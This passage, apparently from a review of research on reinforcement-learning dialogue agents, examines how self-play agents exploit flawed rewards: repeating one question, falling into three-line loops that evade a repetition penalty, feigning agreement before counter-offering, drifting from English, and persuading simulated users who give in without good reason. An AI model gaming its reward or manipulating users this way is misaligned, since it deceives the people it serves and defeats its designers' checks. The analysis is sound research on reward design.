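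Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, rebuilt the 2016 system using conversations from a Chinese web forum. In a test of single replies, it again beat a plain imitation model. Three raters judged 39 percent of its replies irrelevant, senseless or ungrammatical, compared with 48 percent for the imitation model, and 14 percent informative and interesting, compared with 4 percent. But when two copies of the rebuilt system talked to each other, their conversations quickly fell into loops. In one, a speaker says "I come from Shanghai", the other says "I come from Shanghai too", and the first replies "I come from Shanghai too."

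### Questions at the end of replies

Li and colleagues noticed that the trained agents tended to end a turn with a question and hand the conversation back. When asked "How old are you?", the re-ranked model answered "I'm 16", while the trained agent answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?" The researchers printed nine such pairs of replies, which they described as a random sample. Four of the trained agent's nine replies contain a question, compared with one of the re-ranked model's.

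The paper counts this as a success, and it partly is. "About what?" is a better response to "We'd have to talk to him" than "I mean, he's a good guy", because it invites an explanation. But when asked "What's your full name?", the trained agent replied "What's yours?", which is easy to answer but avoids the question. Consistent with this, the judges found the trained agent's replies much easier to answer but hardly any better.

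Agents may add questions partly because the reward averages log-probability over words. In an invented example, the one-word answer "Twelve." has a log-probability of −4.0 in its context, and the agent adds "What's your name?", three words that average −1.0 each because the phrase is common. The average for the whole turn is then (−4.0 − 3.0) / 4, or −1.75. This raises the forward half of the coherence term by 2.25, although the new words have nothing to do with the question the agent was answering. Any stock phrase that is more predictable than the answer before it will also raise the average.

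People add questions too. In 500 forum conversations that Xu and colleagues had native speakers label, about one utterance in six was a question. Frequent questions become a fault when the agent asks them without regard to what it has already been told, and a policy that receives only two turns of history cannot take anything earlier into account.

### Less relevant topics

Li and colleagues report a second problem, that an agent sometimes moved to a less relevant topic mid-conversation. They don't say how often this happened, and they attribute it to the reward's tradeoff between relevance and repetition. In the version rebuilt by Zhang and colleagues, for example, one speaker says "Thank you", the other says "You're welcome", and the first then says that they hate this.

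Changing the subject is normal. In the labelled forum conversations, people did so after 3.39 turns on average, and 78 percent of the conversations contained at least one change. People usually signal how the new subject connects with the old one, or that the old one has run out, but these signals do not increase the reward.

### The loop about names and ages

The most instructive failure is a conversation that goes in a circle. Li and colleagues attribute it to the short history the agents receive. Following the conversation turn by turn shows that the reward, the training and the tests would all have missed the problem.

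The first four turns between the speakers, A and B, are an ordinary introduction. A asks "What's your name?" and B answers "Daniel." A then asks "How old are you?" and B replies "Twelve. What's your name?" On turn 5, A also answers "Daniel.", presumably because both speakers are the same network, which tends to produce that name. On turn 6, B asks "How old are you?" for the first time.

The conversation goes wrong on turn 7, when A replies "Twelve. What's your name?" even though A asked for B's name on turn 1 and B answered on turn 2. B says "Daniel." again on turn 8, A asks "How old are you?" again on turn 9, and the same three lines keep repeating, with the speakers swapping lines each time.

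The information-flow term was supposed to prevent repetition, but it compares each turn only with the same speaker's previous one. A's turns are "What's your name?", "How old are you?", "Daniel.", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "How old are you?" B's are "Daniel.", "Twelve. What's your name?", "How old are you?" and "Daniel." Neither speaker's consecutive turns share a word. The encoder may place two questions fairly close together, so the reward was not necessarily high, but it never dropped to zero, as it would for an exact repetition. The coherence term doesn't penalize the repetition either, because nearly every line is a natural response to the one before.

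The penalty compares a speaker's consecutive turns, which are two places apart in the conversation when two speakers alternate. In a repeating cycle of different lines, those turns are identical only if the cycle has one or two lines. The "See you later" loop has one line, and the loop of "I don't know what you are talking about" and its answer has two. The shortest cycle the penalty can't detect has three lines, like the one in the paper.

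Training may have driven the agents out of the loops that lowered their reward and into the nearest one that didn't. But the paper doesn't report how often three-line loops occurred before and after training, so it can't establish that the agents exploited the reward. Some of the material predates the reward. In 2015, Li and colleagues listed "Daniel." among a mutual-information model's replies to "What is your name?" Without the question after it, "Twelve." would have broken the cycle, and adding a question to an answer became more common with training.

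The two-turn state then keeps the loop going. When A chooses turn 7, the network receives "Daniel." and "How old are you?", the same two lines it received when B chose turn 4. It therefore gives the same probabilities, and if the program prints the most probable reply, it prints the same one. "Twelve. What's your name?" was sensible on turn 4 and is absurd on turn 7 only because of earlier turns that are not in the network's input, so no reward could have trained this policy to treat the two cases differently.

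*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* makes the general point for current language models.

The 2026 paper observes that when a model's output becomes its next input, a loop depends both on the model and on whether the experimenter replaces the old text or adds to it. In 2016, each new turn replaced an old one. A longer history may not have seemed worthwhile then, since *Teaching Machines to Converse* mentions that giving imitation models more than two earlier utterances brought only tiny improvements. But a test of single replies would hardly show the benefit of escaping a loop.

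The agents also could not have learned from experience that the loop was a mistake, because practice conversations had at most five turns. Even if the opening line doesn't count toward the five, a conversation that began with "What's your name?" would have stopped at turn 6, one turn before the first repeated question.

The length measure favours the loop even more. Neither stopping rule applies, because "Daniel." and the two questions are not the sort of phrase on the dull list, and neighbouring turns by the same speaker share no words. Li and colleagues kept test conversations below eight turns to reduce the risk of circular dialogues. This cap limits how much a loop can inflate the average, but this one would still score seven, the highest possible result, compared with the trained agents' average of 4.48. The loop would also have looked like a polite introduction to judges who read only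 five turns.

Comparing each turn with everything the same speaker had said before would catch the loop, but late. On turn 7, three of A's four words repeat turn 1, which is 75 percent of the longer line and just under the paper's threshold. The first exact repetition by one speaker comes after the test is over, when B says "Daniel." for the second time on turn 8.

Later researchers have used checks with similar gaps. Xu and colleagues also stopped a conversation when three turns in a row were nearly identical, but this rule would miss a cycle of three different lines. Maiti and colleagues found their loops by reading the conversations, but the automatic detector they then built flags several consecutive outputs that are close to each other, so it would also miss such a cycle.

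Short tests can miss failures in much more capable models as well. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 2,500 conversations between language-model agents with assigned roles, such as the two sides of a transaction. Some agents dropped their role and began to mirror their partner as conversations grew to seven or more agent turns. Even advanced reasoning models did this in 32.8 percent of cases.

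Li and colleagues called the problem behind these failures fundamental: a manually defined reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation". They also wrote that they could explore only a few candidates and turns, and that ideally the system would receive its rewards from people. The dissertation adds that this would be costly and hard to scale.

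## Choosing the simulated partner

A poor choice of partner can spoil training even when the reward is correct, because the partner's reactions determine which of the agent's habits earn reward. This is clearest in negotiation games, because a program can count the points in a deal without judging the conversation.

### Two agents that learn together

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues had two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and the values never allow both players to get all 10. If the players give up after ten turns, or record different versions of the deal, both get zero. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network then practised by self-play. After each negotiation, every word xₜ that the learning agent had produced received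 the return

R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the number of points the agent won, μ is a running average of earlier scores, T is the length of the conversation and γ is 0.95. Later words count more, and a word 20 places before the last counts about 36 percent as much as the last. The return does not measure the quality of the language.

When both agents learn from such a reward, nothing keeps them using English. If they swapped the words "hat" and "ball", both when speaking and when interpreting each other, every negotiation would end in the same deal and earn the same points. The same is true of any one-to-one relabelling of their messages, so English is one of a vast number of codes with equal scores. Two agents that start in English can drift away from it without losing points, and they gain by doing so if another code is slightly easier for their networks to use. A frozen partner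 prevents this because it continues to interpret "hat" as hat.

The 2016 agents also learned together, but frozen models of human text computed much of their reward. Swapping two words would have lowered their coherence score, which may explain why the agents stayed in recognisable English.

The negotiators had no such protection. Lewis and colleagues found that updating both agents led them away from human language, so they kept the partner fixed. This result gets one sentence in the paper, with no figures, but transcripts of the strange exchanges became famous in the summer of 2017. In The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), an agent called Bob says "i i can i i i everything else", and Alice answers "balls have a ball" followed by "to me" seven times.

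Many newspapers reported that Facebook, where the researchers worked, had shut the agents down in alarm. Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team had stopped those runs because it wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and had then changed the training. A Facebook post from June 2017, weeks before the newspaper reports, had already described both the private language and the decision to freeze the partner.

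It is less clear whether the agents had invented a language. Fortune (2026) translates Bob's line as "I'll have three, and you have everything else." Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that repetition could stand for quantity, so that saying "the" five times might mean five copies of an item. But Alice's line hardly changes from one turn to the next, and text generators also produce repetitive output when they fail. A researcher could settle the question by varying the number of repetitions and checking whether the partner's choice changed. Neither the paper nor the press accounts report such a test.

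### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Language drift can be much harder to notice than it was in Bob and Alice's case. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguished three forms. *Structural drift* is a loss of fluency and grammar. *Semantic drift* is a loss of the ordinary meaning of words, which can happen even in a grammatical sentence. *Pragmatic drift* is a gap between how the partner agent interprets a message and how a person would.

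One study of drift used a simple game in which a speaker and a listener both see two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a message, the listener picks a scene, and both earn a reward if the choice is right. Most of the speakers had first learned to write captions from human examples.

One speaker was then trained on the game's reward alone. It described a scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. This is structural drift. The researchers measured it by the log-probability of the message under an ordinary language model, which averaged −442 for this speaker and about −9 for the captioning model. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground. To detect this semantic drift, the researchers measured how probable the message was given the picture.

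Pragmatic drift needs a different test because the message can be fluent and true. In one game the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, yet the listener picked the right one. The two agents had formed a private convention, in which the sentence might have meant that the hat was yellow, or even that the target picture was darker. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this drift roughly by subtracting people's success rate with a speaker's messages from the partner agent's. The gap was widest for a speaker trained on the reward alone, without human captions. Its partner picked the right scene 98 percent of the time, while people picked it 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

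The researchers also tested whether pragmatic drift could occur without the other two forms. They restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was good English and accurate. When the speaker could learn only how to choose among these captions, its partner succeeded 88 percent of the time and people succeeded 92 percent of the time. When both agents could also adjust the networks that processed the pictures, the partner's success rate rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88 percent, a drop that checking the messages for grammar and accuracy would not have revealed.

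### Learning a frozen partner's weaknesses

Freezing the partner helped keep the negotiating agent's language close to English. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts human text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The extra rounds of imitation training that Lewis and colleagues mixed in also helped. But the agent's results against people showed that the frozen partner had weaknesses.

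The table also includes agents that planned ahead. Before each turn, these agents generated ten possible messages, simulated five complete continuations of each, and sent the message with the best average score. In each pair of scores, the agent's average points come first, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Agent | Against the frozen model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
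| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Self-play training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning only | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Self-play training and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent trained by self-play beat the frozen model easily but scored lower than its human opponents. It also won fewer points from people than the imitation model had before the training, because it reached fewer deals. In the deals it did reach, it averaged 6.4 points, slightly more than the imitation model's 6.2. If it had reached deals as often as the imitation model, its overall average would have been about 4.9.

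Lewis and colleagues explain that people often chose zero points over giving in to a stubborn opponent, but the simulated partner, a frozen model, rarely did. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people. Agents that combined training with planning also frustrated people by opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. In the human data, messages that begin this way usually come at the end of a negotiation, so a model of that data predicts that the partner will accept.

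These habits earned the agent more points against the frozen partner, and the designers wanted it to earn points. The reward was a poor guide only because the partner was unlike a person. A designer who relied on simulated scores would also have been misled about which agent to choose, since the agent that did best against the frozen model was the one that most often failed to reach a deal with people.

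The same thing happened in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, to a partner that had started out as a good substitute for people. They trained a listener on well-chosen human captions and froze it. When they tested it on a speaker that had learned with a different listener, it succeeded 81 percent of the time, as often as people did. They then trained the same type of speaker with the frozen listener. The listener's success rose to 93 percent but people's rose only to 86 percent, so more than half of the gain did not carry over to people. With another type of speaker, the frozen listener's success rose from 71 to 80 percent while people's fell from 71 to 68 percent, though that drop could be chance.

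*Be Selfish, But Wisely*, by Chawla, Wu and colleagues, traces the negotiators' stubbornness to the human data. About 80 percent of the recorded negotiations end in a deal, so a model that imitates them learns to agree to almost anything. In one example, the imitation model accepts a division that gives it zero points out of 10. An agent that trains with this partner can do well without learning to compromise.

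The researchers tried two remedies. One was to change the reward. If x is the agent's score and y its partner's, the "fair" reward is

U = x − 0.75 · |x − y|

so the agent loses points for any inequality, including inequality in its own favour. The other remedy was to keep the selfish reward, U = x, and change the partner. They trained one agent in the standard way, against the imitation model, and then used this stubborn agent as the frozen partner for a new one. If a conversation reached 20 utterances without a deal, both sides got zero. The new agent therefore experienced the cost of refusing to give way.

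Each agent then negotiated with about 100 people. The standard agent failed to reach a deal in 19.8 percent of conversations, while the one that had practised with a stubborn partner failed in 9.7 percent. People also scored more points with the new agent, 6.2 on average instead of 4.7, and liked it better. The new agent itself scored 5.9, compared with 5.6 for the standard agent, but the differences between the agents' own scores were not statistically significant. The fair reward also reduced failures, to 5 to 6 percent, whichever partner the agent had practised with. But practising with a fair partner made a selfish agent slightly worse, raising its failure rate to 24.4 percent, presumably because a fair partner also gives way too easily.

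Chawla and colleagues tried to train an agent against many different partners, but training became unstable when the partner was not fixed. They suggest that the conversations were too short for the agent to work out what kind of partner it was facing.

### Language models on both sides

Large language models start with much better English than the 2017 networks, and they seem to drift less when both sides learn. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) returned to the game of books, hats and balls with the commercial model GPT-3.5. In each round, two copies played 500 games. The researchers kept the conversations that scored above average, trained the model to imitate them, and used the updated model for both players in the next round.

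After up to ten rounds of training, the model's average score in the original game rose from 0.4 to 5.8 when it played a copy of itself, and from 0.8 to 4.9 when it played people. In a cooperative version, where each player earned the sum of both players' points, the score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. The improvement carried over to people even though no partner was frozen and these runs used no human negotiations for training. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for the copies to adapt to each other, or that better language models are more robust.

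However, the model had mainly learned how to complete the game. Before training, two copies reached a valid deal in only 6.8 percent of games, often because the model invented items or submitted a proposal that contradicted the conversation. After training on the original game, they did so in 96.4 percent. Among games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not improve with training. The experiment therefore shows that self-play can teach a model to follow the rules, but gives little evidence that it taught the model to bargain.

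Self-play also made conversations in the original game shorter, and the model used fewer different words. In the cooperative version, conversations became longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew, so the loss of diversity depended on the objective as well as on self-play. Liao and colleagues noticed that long arguments often broke down and scored zero, so keeping only the high-scoring conversations may have removed the long ones.

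A model could also get worse at playing with people while its score against a copy of itself barely changed. In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-3.5 on games played by GPT-4, a stronger model, and then started self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the average score fell from 5.8 to 5.6 against a copy and from 5.8 to 3.6 against people. In a strictly competitive version of the game, the model became better at reaching deals with itself but did not improve against GPT-4.

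More recent work extends self-play to conversations without a clear score. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, trained a single model to play every participant in a conversation, so all sides changed together. For social scenarios, such as a buyer and seller haggling over a price, they used a 7-billion-parameter model and took the reward from a judge model. For the party game Werewolf, where a few players hide their identity from the rest, they used a 4-billion-parameter model and gave each player on the winning team one point.

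In Werewolf, some copies of the model always win, so they earn rewards even when every player has played badly. Jiang and colleagues saw players repeat the game's instructions and mix several languages. Training failed easily until they filtered out poor turns and stopped runs that were going wrong. With these safeguards, the werewolf team's win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent. In the social scenarios, the trained model outscored the original in 100 conversations between them. Another model did the scoring and no people took part, so the study does not show whether the trained model's skills work on people.

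### Partners trained to resist

Designers can also train the simulated user, with a different reward from the agent's. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that most simulated users are too compliant and that high success rates against them are misleading. Their method alternates between training the agent against a frozen user and training the user against a frozen agent.

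For persuasion, emotional support and bargaining, they defined a target state of mind, such as being willing to donate to a charity. A frozen model estimates the user's current beliefs, desires and intentions from the conversation. The agent earns reward for moving this estimate towards the target and loses some for misjudging the user's state. The user's reward for each turn is

r = −w₁ Δs + w₂ q

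where Δs is the movement towards the target, q is a judge model's verdict on whether the user's reply was rational (1 if it was, −1 if it wasn't), and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The first term rewards resistance. The second is there to stop the user from simply refusing everything, since a refusal after a convincing argument would count as irrational.

In 99 test conversations about donating to charity, an agent with 4 billion parameters persuaded an easy simulated user 85.9 percent of the time and a hard one 78.8 percent of the time. An agent trained only by imitation succeeded 61.6 and 57.6 percent of the time. But when Liu and colleagues counted only successes in which the user had behaved rationally, the first agent's rate with the easy user fell to 55.6 percent. In about a third of its successes with that user, then, the user had given in without good reason.

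The gains are also hard to credit to self-play alone, because the full system included scripted help with opening the conversation and asking for the donation. Without that help, the self-play agent persuaded 60 of the 99 easy users and 62 of the hard users, compared with 61 and 57 for the imitation agent. An agent with the scripted help but no adversarial self-play persuaded 67 easy users and 61 hard users. Only the combination did much better, persuading 85 and 78.

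Training a simulated user to resist doesn't guarantee a tougher partner. In a bargaining task where the agent was the buyer, the seller trained to resist was an easier opponent than the one that only imitated people. Although human annotators mostly agreed with the judge's verdicts on rationality, nobody tested whether the agent could persuade a real person. The training method also produced the resistant user, so the agent's success against it is weaker evidence than success against people would be.

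### Copies that talk without further training

Some failures of self-play occur without further training. The best-known example is the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 that ended in gratitude and symbols. In the model's system card, Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and, as quoted in the magazine Nautilus, wrote that it had "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors".

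Other developers' models do this too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached the spiritual or symbolic stages in the first half of a conversation and stayed there. However, the topic they end up on varies by model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises tests in which several Anthropic models each held 200 conversations of 30 turns with copies of themselves. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Opus 4, performativity for the later Opus 4.6, and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5.

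Simulated conversations can drift off task even when the partners are different models. Ko and Geiping describe a debate about school uniforms in which a Google model and an OpenAI model answered each other's thanks and compliments with more of the same until neither was arguing for anything. A person would probably have changed the subject or left.

Being unable to leave may be part of the cause. When Anthropic let the models end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching the spiritual stage. The 2016 agents that kept telling each other "See you later" couldn't leave either, because the program kept prompting them for another line after they had said goodbye. Before blaming the reward for such a loop, a designer should check whether the agents had any way to stop.

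The negotiation work helps separate the effect of talking to a copy from the effect of the reward. Before any training with a reward, two copies of the 2017 imitation model reached a deal in 87.9 percent of games, and nearly all the new sentences they produced were fluent English. Producing "to me to me" therefore took more than talking to a copy; it also took a reward that did not depend on language and a partner that was free to learn. In the Werewolf study, Jiang and colleagues report that their small models often repeated instructions and mixed languages, but not how often they did so before training, so how much the reward contributed is unknown.

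Some failures caused by a reward appear only with certain partners. Training had made Chawla and colleagues' standard selfish agent stubborn, but it deadlocked only when its partner was equally stubborn. When two copies of the agent negotiated, each kept repeating its demands, and they averaged only 1.07 points. Their joint scores imply that they reached a deal in about one game in six. The same agent reached a deal with people in four conversations out of five.

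## Rewards that count questions, sentiment, repetition and similarity

The simulated partner matters less when a program computes the reward from the agent's own words. After 2016, some designers replaced the frozen models' predictions with features visible in the text, such as question marks, cheerful phrases and repeated words. They justified most of these features with research on what people value in a conversation. In an especially informative test, Saleh and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of five such rewards with each of two training methods, then let people chat with all ten agents.

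### What the five rewards measure

The agents started from a model trained to imitate 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat. Each practice conversation opened with a line from that data. The agent and its frozen copy then took three turns each, for seven utterances in all.

The *question* reward was positive when a turn contained both a question word, such as "what" or "how", and a question mark. Saleh and colleagues describe asking questions as part of active listening, citing a 2012 study of listening in first conversations by the communication scholar Graham Bodie and others.

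The *sentiment* reward used DeepMoji, a model trained on tweets to predict which of 64 common emojis fits a piece of text. The reward was a weighted sum of the 64 predictions, with higher weights for happier emojis. The reasoning was that emotion helps create a sense of understanding between people.

The *repetition* reward penalized the agent for reusing words from its earlier turns, except for question words and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "you"). It covered more of the conversation than the 2016 information-flow term, which went back only one turn.

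The *similarity* reward was the cosine between two lists of numbers, which a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder produced from the agent's turn and the partner's line. Saleh and colleagues argue that paraphrasing and matching a partner's style are important for good conversation, citing a study that linked style matching to whether people start a relationship and stay in it.

The *toxicity* reward was also negative. A classifier trained on 160,000 labelled online comments estimated the probability that a turn was abusive, and the program subtracted that probability. This was for safety, because a model that imitates forum posts can pick up the insults in them.

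The cited research supports these rewards only loosely. A good listener's question follows from what the speaker has just said, but the question reward is the same for any question. A sentence encoder mostly measures whether two people's meanings match, which is different from whether their styles match.

Stronger evidence came from an experiment in *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) that varied such features directly. The researchers built 28 versions of a chat model and had more than 100 crowdworkers talk to each version for six turns. Reducing repetition improved every aspect of conversation they measured. Making replies more similar to the user's last line did not help at any setting. A strong push towards similarity produced lists of related words, such as a reply about coffee that named "espresso, latte, tea, etc."

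Asking more questions improved users' ratings of the model up to a point. People in the training conversations asked a question in 28.8 percent of their turns, but users found the model most engaging when it asked one in 65.7 percent of its turns, and rated it the best listener when it asked one in 48.9 percent. A version that asked questions in 99.5 percent of its turns was less engaging, although only 11.9 percent of its users said that it asked too many. The task may have favoured questions, since participants were told to get to know each other.

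A reward for every question keeps rising as the agent asks more, so an agent that maximises it will ask more often than people prefer. A designer could instead reward the agent for staying close to a target rate. See and colleagues did something similar without reinforcement learning by giving their model a target rate for the whole conversation and letting it choose when to ask.

### Rewarding words and rewarding whole replies

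The two training methods of Saleh and colleagues reinforce different decisions. Their model produces a reply in two steps. After each utterance, an upper network updates its summary of the conversation and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The program draws z from that distribution, a list of 600 numbers that acts as a rough plan for the whole reply. A lower network then turns the plan into words, one at a time.

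The first method is ordinary REINFORCE, applied to each word of the reply. The second method also reinforces the plan. It minimises

L = −(α R log p(z | s) + β R log π(a | z, s))

where s is the conversation so far, a is the reply, and R is the return. The first term makes a well-rewarded plan more probable, and the second makes the words more probable given that plan. The constants α and β set how strongly each level learns. This "utterance-level" method therefore keeps the word-level training and adds a second level.

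Both methods raised the sentiment reward and lowered toxicity equally well. The utterance-level method did better on repetition and similarity. Saleh and colleagues explain that sentiment and toxicity depend largely on single words, while repetition and similarity depend on the whole reply.

The question reward was the exception. Word-level REINFORCE scored higher on it because the agent quickly learned to ask one question over and over.

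People then chatted with the ten agents and rated each from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity and how well its replies followed from what the person had said. Each chat had to last at least three turns, and people could continue as long as they liked.

| Reward | Total rating, word level | Total rating, utterance level | Chat length, word level | Chat length, utterance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
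| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 | 12.36 | 11.56 |
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 | 11.02 | 11.12 |
| Toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 | 10.74 | 11.32 |
| Repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 | 11.52 | 10.66 |
| Question | 9.80 | 14.14 | 12.98 | 11.68 |

Training on the question reward produced both the lowest and the highest total user scores among the ten agents. The agent that repeated a question scored 9.80, and the agent trained on the same reward at the utterance level scored 14.14.

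These totals have an unexplained error. Each is 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sum of the four ratings printed beside it. The ratings add up to 11.23 and 15.48 for the two question agents, which are still the lowest and highest totals.

The gap is also too large to dismiss as noise. *Towards Social and Interpretable Neural Dialog Systems* (Saleh, 2020), an undergraduate thesis on the same experiment, reports standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 for the ratings, which came from 50 crowdworkers. The two question agents scored 2.45 and 4.47 for diversity, a difference several times larger than errors of that size would normally produce. Their scores for overall quality, 2.39 and 3.27, were closer, but the difference was still more than twice its likely error. Even the best agent scored below the middle of the scale for quality.

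### Why the training method changed the result

The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the agents learned. The paper doesn't test an explanation, but the word-level update suggests one. Suppose the agent's most common question is "What do you do?" Each time the agent asks it, the question earns the full reward and the update makes its words more probable. The agent then asks it more often, which reinforces it further. A different question would earn no more, so the reward doesn't encourage variety.

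An update to the plan is less specific. It makes the agent more likely to choose plans that lead to questions, and the lower network can turn similar plans into different questions as the conversation changes. In one printed chat, the utterance-level agent asked what the user did for fun, what they liked to do in their life and what music they listened to. Three of its four turns were questions, close to the rate that users in the earlier experiment had found most engaging. However, the second question rephrased the first, which the user had already answered.

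See and colleagues had found a similar contrast in a system with no reward. Their model produced strings such as "Who? When? How?" when they directly raised the probability of question words, but it asked sensible questions when they trained it to reach a target rate of questions.

Another explanation is that users preferred the utterance-level agent because it was less successful at increasing the reward and had a lower question score. Saleh and colleagues did not test whether a word-level agent stopped early in training, at the same question score, would have been equally popular. The result therefore shows that the choice of training method can affect whether a flawed reward does harm, but not that utterance-level training is safe when it runs for longer.

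Utterance-level control also failed to help in one variant, in which Saleh and colleagues alternated between training the two levels and kept word-level updates from changing the upper network. With all five rewards combined, this variant scored a total of 12.24, compared with 14.49 when the two levels learned together.

### The worst agent had the longest chats

Saleh and colleagues recorded chat length as a sign of engagement, since users could leave after three turns. The agent with the repeated question had the longest chats of the ten agents, averaging 12.98. The utterance-level agent trained against repetition had the shortest, averaging 10.66, but the second-highest rating.

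People spent the most time with the agent they rated lowest, possibly because it always asked a question, which gave them an obvious next thing to type. Some may also have stayed to see whether it would ever say anything else. This result weakens Saleh and colleagues' claim elsewhere in the paper that the longer chats with their combined-reward agent are a sign that users were more interested.

### The same exploit without a simulated partner

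The question reward doesn't depend on the partner's reply. In self-play the partner is a frozen copy of the agent, which never gets annoyed by a repeated question, but a more realistic partner would not have directly lowered this reward. An agent called Batch Q learned the same exploit without a simulated partner.

Jaques and colleagues trained an agent, Batch Q, on 14,232 logged pairs of a person's message and a dialogue model's response. The agent held no conversations during training. It used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible next word and chooses the word with the highest estimate. The reward gave 0.5 points for a question word, another 0.5 for a question mark, and other amounts for signs of the user's enjoyment.

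Batch Q learned to ask a question in every turn and to use all 30 tokens the program allowed. In a printed chat, a user greets the agent and it answers with a string of fragments that begins "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." Two turns later, after the user has thanked it for a compliment, it begins with the same words. People who chatted with it rated its quality 1.87 out of 7 and its fluency 2.36.

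This agent's language was much worse than a single well-formed question. Batch Q could not test strange sentences and correct its overestimates of them, and nothing in its training kept it close to ordinary language. When Jaques and colleagues added a KL penalty to the same method, the ratings rose to 2.38 and 3.24.

Jaques and colleagues anticipated this weakness, describing the question reward as "easily exploitable by the agent itself", unlike the parts of their reward that depended on how people had replied.

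### Does mixing rewards prevent exploitation?

Saleh and colleagues argued that a combination of rewards with partly conflicting aims is harder to exploit than any one of them. An agent that repeats a question gains on one part and should lose on another. They tested a weighted sum of all five:

r = 0.15 sentiment + 0.25 question + 0.5 repetition + 0.05 similarity + 0.05 toxicity

The reward penalized repetition and toxicity. Before adding the parts, the program subtracted each part's mean and divided by its standard deviation. This put the parts on a common scale, which the 2016 reward lacked, so the weights are a better guide to each part's influence.

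A second group of 50 crowdworkers rated the results. The utterance-level agent received a total of 14.49, the untuned model 14.27 and the word-level REINFORCE agent 13.84. (In this study the printed totals do match the separate ratings.)

The mixture seems to have prevented the crudest exploit. An agent trained word by word scored 2.39 for quality and 2.45 for diversity when rewarded for questions alone, and 2.89 and 3.67 when rewarded with the mixture. Different people rated the two agents, but the improvement in diversity is large.

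The mixture did not clearly make the agents better than the model they started from. The best agent scored 0.22 points higher than the untuned model on the sum of four ratings, each with a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3. Saleh acknowledges in the thesis that the differences from the baselines were not statistically significant, and estimates that detecting a half-point difference on one rating would take 145 crowdworkers. The published paper had described the utterance-level method as the only one that improved both the rewarded features and quality as judged by people.

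Training on the mixture did little to improve the ratings, but a designer might still want it for other reasons. In a separate check, the untuned model swore in 1.5 percent of its replies to 10,000 test lines, and training against toxicity cut this to less than a third of that rate. Reducing swearing without clearly lowering quality is a real gain for a public chatbot.

The mixture also has a loophole. The repetition penalty exempts question words and stop words, and "What do you do?" contains only exempt words if the stop-word list is a typical one. An agent could ask it every turn and earn the question reward with no repetition penalty. These two components make up three quarters of the mixture's weight. The paper doesn't report whether any agent exploited the loophole, though users rated the word-level agent's diversity at 3.67, compared with 4.43 for the untuned model.

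Removing the exemption would create a different problem. When See and colleagues penalised every word pair that their model had used before, the version meant to ask a question in every turn did so only 79.67 percent of the time, because the penalty blocked ordinary phrases such as "do you" and "what is".

Batch Q is a counterexample to the general claim because its reward was also a mixture, with seven parts weighted between 0.12 and 0.16. Five parts depended on what the user did, such as laughing or writing a longer reply, and a sixth compared the agent's turn with the user's message. The agent exploited the question part, the only one entirely under its control. Adding rewards offers little protection if one is much easier to raise than the others and the others do not penalise the behaviour that raises it.

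### Rewarding the knowledge a conversation conveys

The number of questions or repeated words in a conversation is a poor measure of whether the listener has learned anything. To address this, two later systems gave the agent a fixed body of information and rewarded it for passing that information on.

Bao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Know More about Each Other*, worked at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their two agents each had a short personal profile made of sentences such as "i like to ski", and the aim was for each side to learn about the other. After every turn, the program used keyword matching to judge which facts the speaker had expressed. It kept a running record of the facts covered so far and gave the whole conversation the score

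r = (share of facts covered by the end) − (sum over turns of the share of facts repeated)

If there are five facts, and the agents express three of them and repeat one once, the score is 3/5 − 1/5, or 0.4. The record of expressed facts lasts for the whole conversation, so this reward can penalize repetitions that the 2016 reward missed. In the loop about names and ages, for example, a second "Daniel" would have counted as a repetition if the name had been among the facts.

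Keyword matching is a crude test of whether someone has conveyed a fact. "I never ski" contains the keyword from the profile line "i like to ski" and could count as expressing that line. The score also rewards the agents for reciting their profiles regardless of what the other side has said. To discourage this, Bao and colleagues added a learned coherence score between 0 and 1 for each turn. Over eight turns, coherence can add up to 8 while informativeness can't exceed 1, so coherence may outweigh informativeness even though the formula weights them equally.

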